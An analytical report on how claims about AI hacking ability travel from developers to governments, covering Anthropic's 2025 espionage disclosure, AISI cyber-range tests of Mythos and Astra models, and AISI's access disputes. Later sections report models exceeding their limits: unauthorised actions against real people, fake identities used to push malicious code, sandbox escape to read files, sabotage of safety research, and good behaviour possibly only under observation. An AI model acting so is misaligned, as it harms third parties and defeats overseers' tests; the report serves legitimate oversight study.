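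Indicators would have resolved only some of the doubts. A company that found the attackers' server addresses in its records could confirm that somebody had attacked it from those servers, but it would learn little about whether Claude or a person had planned the attack. An outside investigator would need to read a sample of the logs to test the 80 to 90% claim, and Anthropic could allow that without publishing them.

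### How officials repeated the claim

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers the case in its section on cyberattacks. The main text attributes the claim to "one AI developer", without naming Anthropic or China, and marks the reference with the asterisk the report uses for company sources. The summary at the top of the section states as fact, without attribution, that at least one real incident "has involved the use of semi-autonomous cyber capabilities", so anyone who reads only the summary will not learn that the claim comes from a developer.

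The assessment was more cautious than Anthropic's own account. It used the word "semi-autonomous", said that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish, and warned that AI's effect on the overall number and severity of attacks remained uncertain. These judgements add no evidence about the incident.

The US House Committee on Homeland Security relied on Anthropic even more directly. On 26 November 2025, three Republican chairmen asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to testify. Eleven of the twelve footnotes in their letter (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025) refer to Anthropic's report, and the twelfth refers to a Wall Street Journal article about the same disclosure, published on the same day. The chairmen wrote of Anthropic's disclosures "combined with public reporting", as if the newspaper were a second source. They used phrases such as "according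 to" and "reportedly" when they described the campaign, but then wrote that the incident "demonstrates" what a state-sponsored group can now do. They did mention Claude's fabricated results.

Later accounts of the campaign contained mistakes. CyberScoop opened its article by saying that the hackers had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, confusing the targets with the handful that were breached. In *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), the House Committee on Homeland Security described an attack "against the U.S. company", although the attackers had misused Anthropic's product to attack others. At the hearing on 17 December, Representative Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, called it the first known AI-powered cyberattack "against our country". Anthropic had not said that any of the targets were American. Its witness, Logan Graham, described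 them as foreign governments and global companies, and had to explain twice that nobody had broken into Anthropic itself.

The hearing produced new information, which the committee published in *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, testified that the company had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. He gave a preliminary estimate that Claude, under one human operator, had done the work of a ten-person team, and he explained some of the reasons for the attribution. He was under oath, which makes lying less likely but doesn't correct honest mistakes.

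All four witnesses came from private companies. When Representative Dale Strong asked what CISA and its parent department could see of such incidents, Graham said he was not familiar with the specifics. He also could not name the division of the department that had worked with Anthropic, and offered to follow up. Anthropic had coordinated with "authorities", so some officials may well have seen more, but nobody at the hearing presented evidence gathered by a government.

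Senators Maggie Hassan and Joni Ernst wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to ask about attacks on government agencies or contractors and whether his office knew of other cases in which an autonomous AI agent had been used in a similar way. Their letter also started from Anthropic's report, but an answer from the government's own intelligence could have served as a second source. An early SC Media commentary noted that no government intelligence agency had yet publicly corroborated the attribution.

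The campaign also has an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hacking techniques. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains the catalogue, and many defenders use it. The entry attributes the campaign to a "likely China nexus" group and lists over two dozen techniques. It gives the same source for all of them, and the details match Anthropic's report. MITRE's staff made the account easier to use by sorting it into standard categories, but readers could mistake the long table of techniques for the result of a separate investigation.

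Academic writers may then cite several of these retellings together. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls, treats the campaign as "a qualitative change" and cites Anthropic's report. The next footnote cites the report again, alongside a law firm's memo about it.

### What Anthropic did with the attention

Graham used the hearing to argue for policies Anthropic supported: more government testing of models, better channels for sharing threat intelligence, and continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. He argued that Chinese operators had needed an American model because the restrictions had held back Chinese ones, and that this was why Anthropic could catch them. The case is weak evidence for this. Even if the attribution is right, the group's choice of Claude does not show that it had no alternative, and Graham himself said that many available models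 could soon be able to conduct such an attack.

When Anthropic referred to the campaign again in its September 2026 report, it cited its own earlier work, not the hearing or the international report. The official documents gave Anthropic's claim a larger audience, but in these statements the company did not present them as independent confirmation that the campaign happened.

### Whether later cases confirm the first

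Anthropic now says the method it described in 2025 has spread to every class of attacker it investigates. In one later case, a suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common such attacks are. Anthropic is also the source for both the 2025 report and the later cases, so if it overestimates how much of an attack Claude performs, it could make the same error each time.

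Other companies have also reported evidence, though much of it concerns different uses of AI. Royal Hansen of Google told the House committee that his company had found malware that calls on language models during an attack to write scripts or disguise its own code. He described this development as still nascent. OpenAI had reported in October 2025 that attackers used its models to build basic tools for controlling malware. Volexity, which does not run the models, inferred that one group was using them because of its nonsensical decisions, its pace and the variety of its campaigns. These reports are strong evidence that hackers use AI, but none describes a model running most of an espionage campaign.

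The closest thing to an outside check in Anthropic's later report is Microsoft's own earlier account of how the Russian group stole data and delivered malware through hotel WiFi. That account supports part of Anthropic's description of the Russian operation, but it has no bearing on GTG-1002.

Evidence for the general pattern can make the original case more believable, up to a point. Suppose a reader in 2025 saw a 50% chance that a model of the time could do most of the work in an intrusion, and a 60% chance that, if it could, Anthropic had described Claude's role correctly. If it could not, the description must be wrong, so the reader's overall belief in the description was 30%. Later cases might raise the first figure to 90% and the overall belief to 54%. Even certainty about the ability would raise the overall belief only to 60%, because the remaining doubt is about what happened in September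 2025. Cases from 2026 may also involve better models, which makes them weaker evidence of what was possible a year earlier.

The later cases offer even less support for the attribution to China and, if anything, weaken one argument for it. In 2025 Anthropic emphasised that the operation was sophisticated and well resourced, which suggested that a state was responsible. By September 2026 it had concluded that AI lets individuals run campaigns that once needed many skilled people, and that sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an attack.

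## Britain's own tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra

A government can test a model if the developer gives it access, whereas nobody can rerun a past attack. In 2026 AISI tested how well models from Anthropic and OpenAI could hack into computer systems, and published the results.

The first test followed claims that Anthropic made on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview could "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities", and that it had found thousands of flaws that the software's own developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. Through a programme also called Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to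 over 40 other organisations, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar models. It committed up to $100 million in free use of the model.

At first, outsiders could check only a small part of the total. Anthropic described three flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short digital fingerprint of a document. Once a flaw is fixed, Anthropic can release the document, and anyone can check it against the fingerprint to confirm that Anthropic had the details in April. Until then, outsiders cannot tell from the hash whether the flaw is real or serious.

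### AISI's first test

AISI reported its results from two kinds of test in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. One was capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a weakness in a system and retrieve a hidden "flag", so success is easy to verify. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

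Each of these exercises tests a single skill, whereas a real attack requires many in sequence. AISI therefore also used a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to work through from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

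According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the 32 steps form nine milestones, and a run earns credit for each milestone the model reaches. Partial credit is useful because a pass-or-fail score would have ranked Opus 4.6 level with models that barely got started. But three complete runs raise Mythos Preview's average considerably. They account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed in total, so its other seven runs averaged only about 18 steps, not far above Opus 4.6. The steps may also differ in difficulty, so a model that completes 22 of them is not necessarily two thirds of the way to a successful attack. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

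The range was easier to attack than many real networks because it lacked active defenders and common defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. However, the test may have understated the model's ability in one respect, because AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) and performance was still improving at that limit.

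In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed that range. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, so Anthropic's model was no longer the only one to have completed it. The two Mythos results together suggest an improvement, but the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones would not be enough alone. If both versions had the same success rate, near 45%, a gap at least that large would still occur in about a quarter of such comparisons.

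The two versions caused some confusion. The research group Epoch AI explains that Glasswing participants received the stronger one, while some outside comparisons used the earlier, weaker one, which was very close to GPT-5.5. AISI's April figures apparently also describe the weaker version. An official test result applies only to the version tested, but readers can easily attribute it to another model with the same name.

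### Which claims AISI tested

AISI designed its ranges with help from SpecterOps, a security firm that quotes AISI's thanks in *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a page advertising the firm's services. AISI needed Anthropic to provide an unreleased model but did not need Anthropic's test questions or scores, so AISI's results are new evidence. They are much more relevant to some of Anthropic's claims than to others.

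| Anthropic's claim in April | What AISI tested |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview is a large advance on Claude Opus 4.6 | Tested: 22 steps against 16, and three complete runs against none |
| It can work without human steering | Tested in simulations, after people had given it a goal and network access |
| It surpasses all but the most skilled humans | Not tested directly: AISI estimated how long a person would take |
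| It has found thousands of unknown flaws in real software | Not tested: experts had built the weaknesses into the range |

The last claim was the main reason for Project Glasswing. Finding a flaw that the developers of a widely used program have missed for decades is a different task from getting through a network in which experts have left a route. The tasks draw on related skills, so a model that succeeds at one is more likely to succeed at the other. But AISI did not examine the flaws Anthropic had reported, and it did not endorse the total in its post.

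### How Anthropic cited the result

On 22 May, Anthropic wrote in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Several partners had told Anthropic that they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Anthropic wrote that this "tallies with external testers' experience", and its first example was AISI's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges.

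Anthropic described the finding correctly, though it left out the number of failed attempts and the absence of defenders. But the citation follows a statement about bugs in partners' software, which AISI had not studied. The phrase "tallies with" is modest and accurate, since the two are consistent. How much more confident a reader should become depends on how often a model that couldn't find thousands of unknown flaws would still pass AISI's test. If a model with that ability would complete the ranges 80% of the time, and a model that lacked it but was good at hacking simulated networks would complete them 50% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1.6. A reader who began at 50% should then move to about 62%. AISI's result is strong evidence for the narrower claim that Mythos Preview can carry out long attacks on weak networks, even without Anthropic's evidence.

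Other evidence in the update is more relevant. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla knows its own code and had to decide which reports deserved a fix. The update also includes praise from XBOW, a security company, and high scores on two academic benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, whose development Anthropic had supported. Anthropic chose all these examples, so they do not show how a typical outside tester judged the model.

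Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, and it published enough figures to trace its claim to evidence outsiders can inspect. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of those. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 and projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws, which is reasonable only if the firms checked a representative sample. If they started with the most convincing reports, the true figure would be lower.

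By then Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws. The maintainers had fixed 75, of which 65 had public advisories. Outsiders can look up only those 65, but they can do so without relying on AISI's authority. The firms' checks are also better evidence here than a government test of a different skill, even though readers see only totals that Anthropic compiled.

### Bruce Schneier's objection

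The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, rejected the wider claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding software flaws, calling it "just not true". He complained that journalists had repeated Anthropic's statements so uncritically that the claim had become "common wisdom". He also found it odd that maintainers had fixed so few of the flaws and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details.

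Schneier's complaint about the press describes circular reporting, but it doesn't apply to AISI, which had its own results. Those results count somewhat against him, because Mythos Preview outperformed other models on AISI's ranges. But he was disputing how the models compared at finding unknown flaws in real software, and AISI had not made that comparison. Schneier offered no comparison of his own in the post. One of his readers replied that, without the unreleased data, he could not yet say that the claim was false. The existence of two versions may also explain part of the disagreement.

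Anthropic had explained the low number of fixes by saying that many of its reports were recent, that the usual convention allows 90 days before disclosure, and that some overworked maintainers had asked it to slow down. These reasons are plausible, and publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. But Anthropic also wrote that a serious bug took two weeks to fix on average. That is hard to reconcile with fixes for only 14% of those it had reported, unless most of the reports were very new or the average covers only bugs that maintainers had already fixed. Anthropic could have answered Schneier on this point, at no risk to users, by publishing a table of reporting dates without technical details.

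### A network with no planted route

AISI had written in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models. Its next major report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), came out on 1 December. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its designers deliberately left no route for the model to find, unlike those of The Last Ones. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI spent five months on the range and built it with SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design.

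GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 attempts it finished, and an unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, failed every time, although AISI noted that more time, tokens or different prompts might have helped. Luck is a much less likely explanation for these results than for 3 successes in 10.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
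|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The five hours in Constantin's headline refer to the fastest run, which cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that people had spent five months building the range. Some reports contrasted the five hours with those five months, as if people had spent them attacking the range.

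AISI also reported that both Astra models carried out "original and experimental security research", in which they formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before.

A setup mistake made the test easier than AISI had planned. The models had no login details, but they began with more access to internal systems than intended, roughly what an attacker would have after gaining a foothold. GPT-5.6 Sol apparently had the same advantage and still failed, which suggests that the mistake did not make the range trivial. However, the test cannot separate breaking in from moving around inside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. Zero Energy was also smaller than most company networks, and it had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders.

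AISI had tested the models with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. Its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), states that the results therefore do not reflect performance with the safeguards on, as in public use. Switching them off was the right choice for measuring ability, because a refusal reveals little about whether a model could do the task. But estimating how likely a criminal is to succeed with the public version also requires knowing how well the safeguards work, and much of the published evidence on that comes from OpenAI. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company reported that Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests in a set of tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

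### OpenAI's definition of "Critical"

AISI also said that its results supported OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in the company's safety framework. In August OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out this level for Astra. On 1 September it concluded that the model met the threshold, which went further than its precautionary decisions about biology.

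Under OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise new attacks on hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish.

The evidence OpenAI published in September mostly concerned software flaws, including those Astra had found in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. AISI tested attacks on a whole network and said its results supported the second condition in particular. Its report is therefore a second source for the rating, which OpenAI had given GPT-6 Astra three months earlier. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High", so the range separated the three models in the same way as the company's ratings.

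Even if every number AISI published is correct, whether the Astra models met the second condition depends on how strictly OpenAI's wording is read. "Hardened" could describe a network with strong automated controls, like Zero Energy, or one that also has security staff on duty. The evaluator Irregular found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". It also found the model hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection (52% against 51%), a skill Zero Energy did not test. "From start to finish" is also open to dispute because of the extra access.

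It is also hard to see how the test could have counted against the rating. If both Astra models had failed, OpenAI could have relied on the first condition, or argued that AISI had not got the models to show their full ability. The results would have been better evidence about the rating if AISI and OpenAI had agreed beforehand which result would contradict it.

A more basic difficulty is that OpenAI set the threshold to decide when it needs stronger safeguards, whereas a government needs to know who is in danger and how soon. AISI had found in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, which a clinic or a small business may well have. That finding would not make a model Critical under OpenAI's definition, because the targets were not hardened. A government that treated "Critical" as the point where danger begins would start to worry about clinics and small businesses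 too late.

The threshold also leaves the company to decide what to do when a model reaches it. OpenAI itself judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. AISI's support for the rating does not cover that judgement, although a phrase such as "the government agrees with OpenAI's assessment" could easily suggest that it does.

Officials nevertheless have a good reason to use a developer's threshold, because it lets them hold the company to its own promises. If AISI had found Critical abilities in a model that OpenAI had rated High, the company could not easily have dismissed the standard as unfair or irrelevant. Officials can do this and still report what they measured in their own terms. In April, AISI reported without using an Anthropic threshold that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. That finding would remain true even if every developer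 rewrote its framework. AISI also expects to test other companies' models on Zero Energy, which would allow a direct comparison between developers whose scales differ.

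## What the UK AI Security Institute needs from developers

AISI could test Mythos Preview and the Astra models only because Anthropic and OpenAI agreed. AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that changing this would take legislation.

Until recently, AISI could rely on developers to give it access voluntarily. On 3 August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Paul Sandle of Reuters that AISI had pre-release access to almost every frontier model from Western companies, and that only the United States could claim the same. He added that the government would consider regulation if the voluntary system stopped protecting the public. Within a month, Anthropic had released a model that AISI had not seen.

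AISI needs no permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But in 2026 it found that two leading open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. New dangers will therefore usually appear first in closed models, and AISI has to ask developers for access to those.

### What the companies have agreed to

In 2025 AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), made a public agreement with each of the three main developers. None is legally binding, and AISI's work takes up only a small part of each. *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is mostly about public services and economic growth. *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) also covers infrastructure. The most recent, *Memorandum of Understanding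 between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), includes plans for a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum.

| | Anthropic (February) | OpenAI (July) | Google DeepMind (December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Nothing | Nothing | "Priority technical access" to frontier models |
| Information | Possible use of Anthropic's data on how people use its models | Possibly a new programme for sharing technical information | More exchange on capabilities, economic effects and security risks |
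| Joint research | Continued work on capabilities and security risks | Possible safety research | Research on safety, security and society's resilience |
| Publication of test results | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Google DeepMind made the firmest commitment, which lasts 36 months, but its term "priority" is vague. AISI could receive a model a month or a day before release, with or without the safeguards that block dangerous requests. None of the three texts specifies which version AISI gets, how long it can keep testing, or whether it can publish an unwelcome result without the company's consent.

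Other agreements may settle these points. All three texts allow for separate binding agreements, and a company would normally want a confidentiality contract before letting outsiders test an unreleased model. If such contracts exist, they probably affect AISI's independence more than the public memoranda do.

Google DeepMind and AISI announced a separate research agreement on the same day as the memorandum. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) describes shared access to Google DeepMind's models, data and ideas, and joint publications. It names three research topics: monitoring a model's written reasoning, AI's social and emotional effects, and its effects on the economy. AISI's shorter announcement, *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, mentions shared data and ideas but not models, and leaves out the social and emotional effects.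 Both mention joint publications, but these would report joint research, which is separate from AISI's right to publish its own verdict on Gemini.

The companies have often given AISI more than they promised. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given AISI and its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to its models at various stages of development. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) adds that the testers received internal security information, early safeguards and configurations not offered to the public. Anthropic used their findings to change its defences.

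This generosity is understandable, because the companies get expert security testing in return. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the institute's work is meant to help governments understand AI's risks and to help developers strengthen their systems. Helping developers gives AISI some bargaining power, since a company that shuts it out loses a useful service. It also makes AISI partly a contributor to the safeguards it assesses.

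### The 2026 access dispute

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. About a week later, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had not submitted the model to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before a release.

Anthropic had announced that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others at home and abroad. This does not explain why the restriction applied to a government tester. Ticong pointed out that Anthropic had also restricted the previous model, Mythos 5, to selected American organisations after a US government review, but AISI had still been able to test it.

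The Cabinet Office said only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Officials seem to have been more worried in private. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described fears in Britain that the US would become the only country to review the most advanced models. The fears had some basis, since in June the US had temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5 (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

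On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior US official told Politico the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them. The official gave the reason as "they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. According to the same article, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

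A policy of testing in America first would explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. But AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same week Mythos 5.1 came out. Either US agencies had already finished testing Astra, or the policy was less uniform than the official suggested.

The White House then changed its mind, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October. Reuters' summary of that report, carried by the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), added that the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to questions. AISI's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra are better evidence that access resumed, at least to OpenAI's models, because AISI tested the model with its cyber safeguards off, which presumably required OpenAI's help. Neither Reuters' summary nor the December results show whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

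Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days, but that is the time between Politico's and the Telegraph's reports of the two decisions, not how long the restriction lasted. If the same policy had already kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI on 1 September, the restriction lasted at least 40 days.

The coverage of the dispute shows how many reports can rely on few sources. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), Stan's article and Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) all relied on Politico for the White House's request. The only additional source among them was Bloomberg's British official. Kelly's article also called the request the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, but Politico had established only what the White House asked for, not what each company did with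 the models it launched that week.

AISI can still test a model after its release, but the developer then has less opportunity to change the safeguards before people use it. The dispute also showed that a company's willingness to give access may not be enough, because its home government can object. A British law could require companies to give access, but it would not bind the White House.

### Testers who used to work for developers

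AISI also needs people who know how to get the most out of a frontier model, and many of them have worked at the companies it tests. CEPA, a think tank, says the institute hired top talent from Google DeepMind and other leading labs, and suggests that this helped it gain the companies' trust. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and an AI adviser to the prime minister, also worked at OpenAI.

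AI companies pay more than AISI, so it has to attract staff in other ways and may lose them back to industry. A tester who might later want a job at Anthropic or OpenAI has a reason not to offend either company. This calls for caution, but it does not show that anyone has softened a result.

The memoranda do little about such conflicts. In their memorandum, Google DeepMind and DSIT say they do not intend to do anything that could create an organisational conflict of interest in a future procurement. This protects rival bidders for government contracts, but it does not stop a former Google employee from assessing Gemini or require a tester to wait before joining Google. AISI's staff work in a government department, so the civil service's general rules on outside interests and later employment should apply to them, but the memoranda add no rules designed for AI testers.

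The technical skill is still valuable. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes how a team led by Xander Davies sent a model thousands of automated prompts until it gave a recipe for a lethal mixture. The team also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. Less experienced testers might have given up earlier and concluded that the safeguards worked.

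The drawback may be that AISI's staff share the developers' ideas about which dangers matter and how to measure them. There is some evidence of overlap. AISI and Google DeepMind chose research topics together, and AISI has worked with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on monitoring models' reasoning. If all four overestimate how reliable that monitoring is, none of them is well placed to notice.

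The overlap is far from complete, however. AISI has also published research on fraud, political information for voters, child sexual abuse material and the persuasive power of chatbots. These subjects are not closely related to the bioweapons and hacking thresholds that the companies use to decide on safeguards. Not all of AISI's leaders came from industry either. The encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute* lists Adam Beaumont, an earlier interim director, as a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. People with that background can draw on secret knowledge of real attackers, which AISI cites as one of the main advantages of state testing.

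Critics also infer influence from the wider commercial relationship. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* argues that regulators who come to depend on OpenAI's tools will be more inclined to favour it. This is a prediction about incentives, but it is plausible, particularly as DSIT both oversees AISI and promotes the use of AI. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, noted that the government announced its agreement with Anthropic alongside a significant change in its approach to AI safety. The timing does not show that Anthropic asked for the change.

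AISI's disclosure about Mythos 5 offers a rough check on whether the institute avoids offending developers. In the summer of 2026, AISI disclosed that agents had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its own cyber tests. Ticong reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. In one case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project, using invented identities to win the maintainer's approval, but the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the cyber safeguards, so the episode embarrassed the institute as well as Anthropic.

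A few weeks later, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Someone at AISI could reasonably wonder whether the two events were connected, but there are other explanations. The White House wanted to test new models first, and Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations after the incident while it tightened its controls. AISI did not noticeably soften its reporting. On 28 September, four days after Politico's story, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI continued to cooperate after that finding, and AISI went on to test GPT-6.2 Astra.

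These cases are evidence that AISI doesn't suppress everything a company dislikes. They are weaker evidence that it publishes everything, because outsiders can't tell how many findings it has kept private.

### When the company publishes the government's result

AISI has never published all its results. According to techUK (2024), a trade association, AISI planned in its early months to keep detailed findings and methods private so that nobody could use them to manipulate the tests. It has since released full accounts of some tests, including those of Mythos Preview and Astra. For other work it has published only combined figures. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes combined results from over 30 models, which are useful for following general progress but less useful for judging one company's product.

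Officials sometimes let developers report what came out of government testing. In September 2025 NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had published posts on security improvements that followed from CAISI's joint work with AISI, and directed readers to the companies' websites. AISI welcomed the companies' accounts. OpenAI described its account as examples of "real-world security improvements in practice". The governments had produced the evidence that the companies reported, but the companies could choose which examples to include, and accounts of improvements would probably leave out weaknesses that had not been fixed.

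The same problem affects system cards. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said its automated assessment had found Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour to be "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". Misaligned behaviour here includes deceiving users and helping them with misuse.

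According to *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from Simula's research centre on AI security and safety, the card also reports that AISI found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula's researchers objected that Anthropic had reported this quietly, beneath a reassuring headline, and called it the clearest sign that the company had presented the model as better than the evidence showed.

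Both statements can be true. Suppose an assessment averages the rates of 20 kinds of bad behaviour, each occurring 1% of the time. If one of them rises to 7%, the average rises only to 1.3%, and a company could honestly call the overall level low and similar to before. A reader who cares about that one behaviour would still want to know that it had become seven times as common. Anthropic's automated assessment also differed from AISI's test, so one could detect a change that the other missed.

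AISI's blog lists no separate post on its pre-release tests of Mythos 5. The nearest is a post from April, six weeks before the card, on AISI's method for testing whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Without AISI's own account, even the meaning of the result is unclear. Simula explains it as a model working against attempts to test its own behaviour, whereas the title of AISI's April post suggests sabotage of safety research more generally. Simula's summary also gives only the ratio, and a seven-fold increase could be from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%.

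Anthropic still deserves credit for including a result that reflects badly on its model, which it could have tried to leave out. The card also made the finding public when the model came out, which a separate government report might not have done. Simula noted similar regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and found that Anthropic disclosed more than its competitors in some respects. But the developer controls the card's headline, the order of its contents and any later changes. Anthropic made corrections two days after publication, including one to a minor error in how it had described one figure.

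The company can also decide how serious an outsider's finding sounds. In its documentation for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that an unnamed testing partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its isolated test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated the incident "low severity". That may be right, but readers don't have the partner's rating.

AISI's publications on the Mythos 5 incident show what a separate account can add. After its first report, AISI investigated in October why the model had behaved as it did, while Anthropic made its own assessment. In simulations, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs with Mythos 5 and 30% with Mythos 5.1, and cautioned that these rates did not predict real-world behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agreed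 that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being tested. This matters because a model that behaves well only under observation is not safer in use. If only Anthropic had published, the public might not have learned of the disagreement.

### Whether companies act on outside findings

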